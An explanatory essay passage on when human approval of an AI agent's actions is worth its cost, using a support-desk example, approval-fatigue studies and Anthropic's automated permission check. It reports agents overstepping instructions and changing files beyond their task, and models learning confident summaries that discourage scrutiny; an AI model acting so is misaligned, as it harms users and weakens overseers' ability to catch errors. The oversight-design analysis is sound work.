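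The cut-off points depend on what each outcome is worth. If a wanted action gains the user *B* and an unwanted one costs *H*, acting beats doing nothing when the probability that the user wants the action is above *H* / (*H* + *B*). Suppose that automatically resolving a ticket saves three minutes of work, worth $1.50 at $30 an hour, and wrongly resolving one costs $50. The AI system should then resolve the ticket only if it is at least 97% sure that the fix worked.

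The thresholds change if the system can ask a support worker. If the worker can give the right answer in two minutes, a question costs $1. The system should then leave the ticket open when it is less than 67% sure, ask between 67% and 98%, and close the ticket above 98%. If an undo button cut the cost of an error to $10, the system could close the ticket at 90%. A customer's reply of "I'll try that tonight" should leave the system well below 90% sure.

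Horvitz also recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly under uncertainty. If LookOut couldn't determine which day a message referred to, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. The support desk could similarly use a status such as "awaiting confirmation".

An agent can also search for the answer itself before it interrupts anyone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) calculates how long it should keep searching. In one example, the agent should ask at once if the penalty for submitting a question is 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches if the penalty is 8, and after six if it is 60. Even a very high penalty delays the question without preventing it.

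A company can choose a different level of automation for each part of a job. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They rate the automation of each part on a ten-point scale. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 7, the computer acts and then reports what it did, and at level 10 it decides and acts without any human involvement. The choice of level depends first on how automation affects the people involved, including their workload, alertness and skills, and then on its reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. The support desk could let the AI system read and sort every message unaided but keep the decision to resolve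 a ticket at level 5 or 6.

People may also be more willing to use an imperfect system if they keep some control over it. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to forecast students' test scores and told them that a statistical model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a second study, the size of the allowed adjustment made little difference. The model was chosen by 71% of people who could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles and 68% of those limited to 2, compared with 47% of those who couldn't adjust them.

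The adjustments did little to improve accuracy. In a third study, people who chose to adjust the model's forecasts within the 10-percentile limit missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the forecasts unchanged and 20.3 for those who adjusted freely. An approval button might likewise make support staff more comfortable with the AI system without helping them catch many of its errors.

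### A rule for reviewing a change

Whether a review is worth its cost depends on four quantities: the chance that the change is wrong (*p*), the share of wrong changes that a reviewer catches (*d*), the full cost of an error that nobody catches in time (*C*), and the cost of the review (*r*). On average, a review prevents a loss of *p* × *d* × *C*, so it is worth doing when

*p* × *d* × *C* > *r*

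Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of errors and each review costs $1.

| Chance of error | Cost of an uncaught error | Expected gain from a review | Worth $1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 | $1.75 | Yes |
| 1% | $50 | $0.35 | No |
| 5% | $10 | $0.35 | No |

The second row covers the support desk, which had four wrong tickets in 400. The third row shows that a company needs fewer approvals if it makes errors easy to undo.

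*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule of the same form for software that reads financial documents. It compares the error rate before and after review, which makes it easy to include mistakes that reviewers introduce. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of errors but also introduce errors into 1% of the correct tickets. Review would cut an error rate of 5% to about 2.5%, but would raise an error rate of 1% to about 1.3%. In the Delft study, people who could edit a correct plan for setting alarms similarly ended up with worse results.

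### What an uncaught error costs

The $50 for the bakery's ticket might cover a credit note, a phone call and an apology. It should also cover the checking people do because they no longer trust the system, since a review that prevents the error also prevents that checking.

If one uncaught error in ten leads to a week of extra checks like the one in the earlier calculation (600 items at $1 each), the average cost of an error rises by $60 to $110. Reviewing every ticket at a 1% error rate would then gain $0.77 per ticket, which is still less than the review costs. If one error in five had that effect, the average cost would be $170 and the gain $1.19. Review is therefore worthwhile only if more than about 15% of uncaught errors lead to such a week, and nobody has measured that share.

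The amount of rechecking that silent errors cause would be difficult to measure, because it depends on how many errors come to light. It also can't be added up error by error, because a second error in the same week won't make staff recheck the same 600 items. Some of the rechecking finds real mistakes, so it isn't wasted.

If a manager leaves lost trust out of *C*, *C* will be too low and the company will do too little review. But a manager who guesses at the loss can justify any amount of review by guessing high enough. The company could get its own rough figure by recording the hours each department spends rechecking after an error.

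### When people approve almost everything

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to approve requests without reading them when there are many. Because of it, the assumed catch rate of 70% could be far too high. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of its permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported a figure of 97%.

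If 99 requests in 100 are safe, a careful user should approve 99, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. An experiment in the same announcement is more troubling. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

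People did better in other experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who answered an agent's permission requests refused about 60% of the actions that went beyond its task. If errors occur 5% of the time and each costs $50, a $1 review is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches at least 40% of them. The table compares that threshold with these results and two from the studies of traceability tools.

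| What people checked | Share of errors caught | Expected gain from a review |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands, after 50 or more requests | about 5% | $0.13 |
| Dangerous commands, all testers | 13.6% | $0.34 |
| Code with faults that the automatic check didn't cover | 39% | $0.99 |
| Actions beyond the agent's task | 60% | $1.49 |
| A web agent's answers, with a checklist | 65% | $1.63 |

Anthropic published its experiment to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own code and had little to lose by clicking "approve", so they may have been less careful than people who would have to repair the damage themselves.

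The automated check's results weaken the case for human review. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Of the 116 it let through, people had stopped only 6. If such a check cut a 5% error rate to about 0.55% and people then caught 5% of the remaining errors, each $1 review would save about one cent.

That comparison holds for errors an automated check can detect. Anthropic's check looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, and marking a ticket as resolved is none of these. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. Taking "I'll try that tonight" as confirmation is a similar mistake. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes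 changes to live infrastructure themselves.

People may also turn off approval requests if an agent asks too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Broad permission is risky too. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others as well.

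The remedy is to ask people for approval less often and to show them something they can judge. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans it presents, so they don't approve everything by reflex, though the Delft study showed that rejecting a plan isn't the same as spotting an error. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a screen that shows what a pending action would lead to, given what the agent has already done. People decided faster and approved fewer unsafe actions with this screen than with a log containing the same evidence, though the sample was too small to be sure about the approvals. For the bakery's ticket, such a screen would display "This will bill the customer on Friday" and the owner's reply.

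### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) raises a deeper objection than fatigue, which is that supervising an AI system gradually erodes the skills that supervision needs. A support worker who approves statuses all day no longer solves customers' problems, and so gets worse at telling whether a problem has been solved. The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

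Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approval could make the AI systems worse. If developers train a model on what users approve, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the model may learn to write confident summaries that discourage close reading.

Much of their evidence is about the use of AI or automation in general. One study they cite measured brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. It is reasonable to expect a similar decline in people who approve an agent's changes, but this evidence doesn't show how fast or how large it would be.

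Some evidence also suggests that people adapt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced approving actions in advance with watching and stepping in. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that adaptation will be enough, because following a multi-step plan as it unfolds is much harder than judging a page of search results.

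They are probably right about silent errors, because people can interrupt an agent only if they notice something is wrong. People most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Nothing about the bakery's ticket would have prompted anyone to interrupt.

Some of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues list would suit a support desk. Staff can take turns reviewing and regularly handle tickets without AI. The company can make sure the reviewer doesn't benefit from a high number of resolved tickets. It can also plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches, which estimates *d* directly. If the manager plants 20 wrong statuses and the reviewer finds 8, the estimate is 40%, the break-even point in the example. With so few tickets, though, the true rate could be anywhere from 19% to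 64%. The manager also has to remove the planted errors before billing acts on them.

### When waiting does harm

A review takes more than the reviewer's two minutes if the change has to wait in a queue. Suppose each ticket waits a day for approval and the delay costs $2 on average in annoyed customers and repeated questions. The review then costs $3, which is too much to justify even in the example with a 5% error rate. SiliconANGLE's *Why ‘human in the loop’ falls short* (2026), a consultant's commentary, points out that automated systems act in seconds while meetings, approvals and legal reviews take hours to months. Anthropic reports that at companies that adopted Claude Code's automatic mode, people who used it completed about 25% more code changes. But the most productive programmers may have been the first to switch it on, so the mode may not explain the whole difference.

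In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), 64% of participants preferred an agent to do a piece of work overnight, even when immediate help would have taken only ten minutes to review and disrupted nothing else. Almost all (98%) would accept overnight help even if they had to revise the result in the morning. Such work can wait for a morning review with little harm.

Even when a change must take effect immediately, its consequences can sometimes be delayed. The support desk could let the AI system mark tickets as resolved at once but have the billing software wait seven days before sending an invoice. The bakery's owner wrote again six days after the ticket was wrongly marked as resolved, so the complaint would have arrived in time to stop the charge, without anyone reviewing the AI system's changes. The company would be paid a week later, and the owner would still have missed Thursday's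 call.

Some actions, such as blocking a stolen credit card, have to happen at once. Waiting for approval could do more harm than most mistakes would, so the system should act first and report afterwards, which is level 7 on the ten-point scale. The report still matters because somebody may have to unblock the card.

### What if the models keep improving?

Review becomes less worthwhile as models improve. If the AI system got only one ticket in 1,000 wrong, an uncaught error would have to cost more than about $1,430 before reviewing every ticket at $1 each was worthwhile. People already step in less as agents improve. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A company that kept the same approval rules across several generations of models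 would almost certainly be reviewing too much.

But companies tend to give better agents more important work, where errors do more harm. An agent that has done well with ticket statuses may be allowed to issue refunds next.

The remaining errors may also be harder to notice, as the DELEGATE-52 results suggested. Errors that are harder to notice are more dangerous, and human review is less useful against them, so they are a better reason for undo and delayed billing than for more approvals.

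Mitchell and colleagues dispute the expectation that training will eventually make agents reliable enough to need no oversight. They argue that it assumes advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on users' approval can't provide them if users approve things they haven't read. The support manager doesn't have to predict what models will do in five years, because the rule uses this month's error rate, which the manager can measure.

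### Reviewing some changes and not others

Most practical designs require a person to approve some of an agent's actions but not all of them. One option is to require approval only for actions that people can't undo or that outsiders will see. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person, based on how reversible each action is and how much damage it could do. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* already works this way, letting the agent run freely on their own code but going back to reviewing each step when the work touches other teams.

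Requiring approval only for irreversible actions could remove most approval requests. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. But whether an action is irreversible depends on what it triggers. Marking a ticket as resolved is easy to undo, so a simple filter would let the AI system do it without review, even though it triggers an invoice that the company can't unsend. A filter that accounted for the invoice would send all 300 resolved tickets a week to a reviewer, which is too many.

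Reviews save more money when they focus on the changes most likely to be wrong. Suppose three of the week's four errors are among the 30 tickets with an ambiguous reply such as "I'll try that". The error rate in that group is 10%, so each review saves an average of $3.50. For the other 370 tickets, the average is about nine cents. The next table compares the weekly cost of several policies, including both reviews and missed errors. The last column uses a higher cost per error to account for lost trust.

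| Policy | Cost of reviews | Total if an uncaught error costs $50 | Total if it costs $150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve nothing | $0 | $200 | $600 |
| Approve all 400 changes | $400 | $460 | $580 |
| Approve the 300 that lead to an invoice | $300 | $360 | $480 |
| Approve the 30 with ambiguous replies | $30 | $125 | $315 |
| Approve those 30 and check 20 others at random | $50 | $145 | $335 |

Approving every change is the most expensive policy if each error costs $50, and only slightly cheaper than full automation if each error costs $150. Reviewing only the ambiguous replies is much cheaper than either policy. But this saving depends on knowing where the errors are, and the manager learned about the ambiguous replies only because the bakery complained.

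Random sampling is a way to find errors without waiting for a complaint. The 20 random checks in the last row cost $20 a week and will seldom catch an error in time, but over a few months they show whether errors are occurring outside the ambiguous group. Nobody has to wait for these checks because they happen after the change.

Reviewing a sample of an AI system's actions is worth more when errors spread. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an unreviewed action causes expected harm equal to a third of the cost of reviewing it. That harm is too small to justify review if each action is considered alone. If errors do more harm when the steps that follow are also unreviewed, however, reviewing about a fifth of the actions gives the lowest total cost. The exact share depends on how fast errors are assumed to spread. Participants in *Auditing and Controlling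 AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), who reviewed an agent's work one step at a time, said this control became more valuable as tasks grew more interdependent.

People could also approve rules instead of individual changes. Under the scheme in *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026), an agent acts freely within agreed limits, asks when it reaches them, and stops or hands over the work beyond them. The more serious the action, the surer the agent has to be that it is within the limits. But good limits are hard to write. In the permission experiment, people who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who only answered requests, although just 16 people in that first sample had written rules. The support desk might do better to base its rules on errors it has already found.

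A company can widen the system's autonomy as its record improves. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) recommends moving in stages from human approval towards independent action, while keeping monitoring and undo in place throughout. The manager can use the review rule to set the stages. If a review costs $1 and catches 70% of errors, approval stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below a certain level. The manager can calculate how many random checks must find no errors to show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the rate is below that level.

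| Cost of an uncaught error | Review stops being worthwhile below | Clean checks needed | Weeks at 20 checks a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 14.3% | about 20 | 1 |
| $50 | 2.9% | about 100 | 5 |
| $500 | 0.29% | about 1,050 | 52 |

These checks have to compare each ticket with the facts, because a faulty system will have a clean record if the reviewer misses its errors. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) also argues that a system must earn its autonomy again whenever the model, the way its agents work together or the controls on its actions change. For password tickets, where a mistake costs $10, a new model would need only another week of checks. For refunds that could cost $500 each, the company would probably replace the model before the year of checks was over, so a person should keep approving them.
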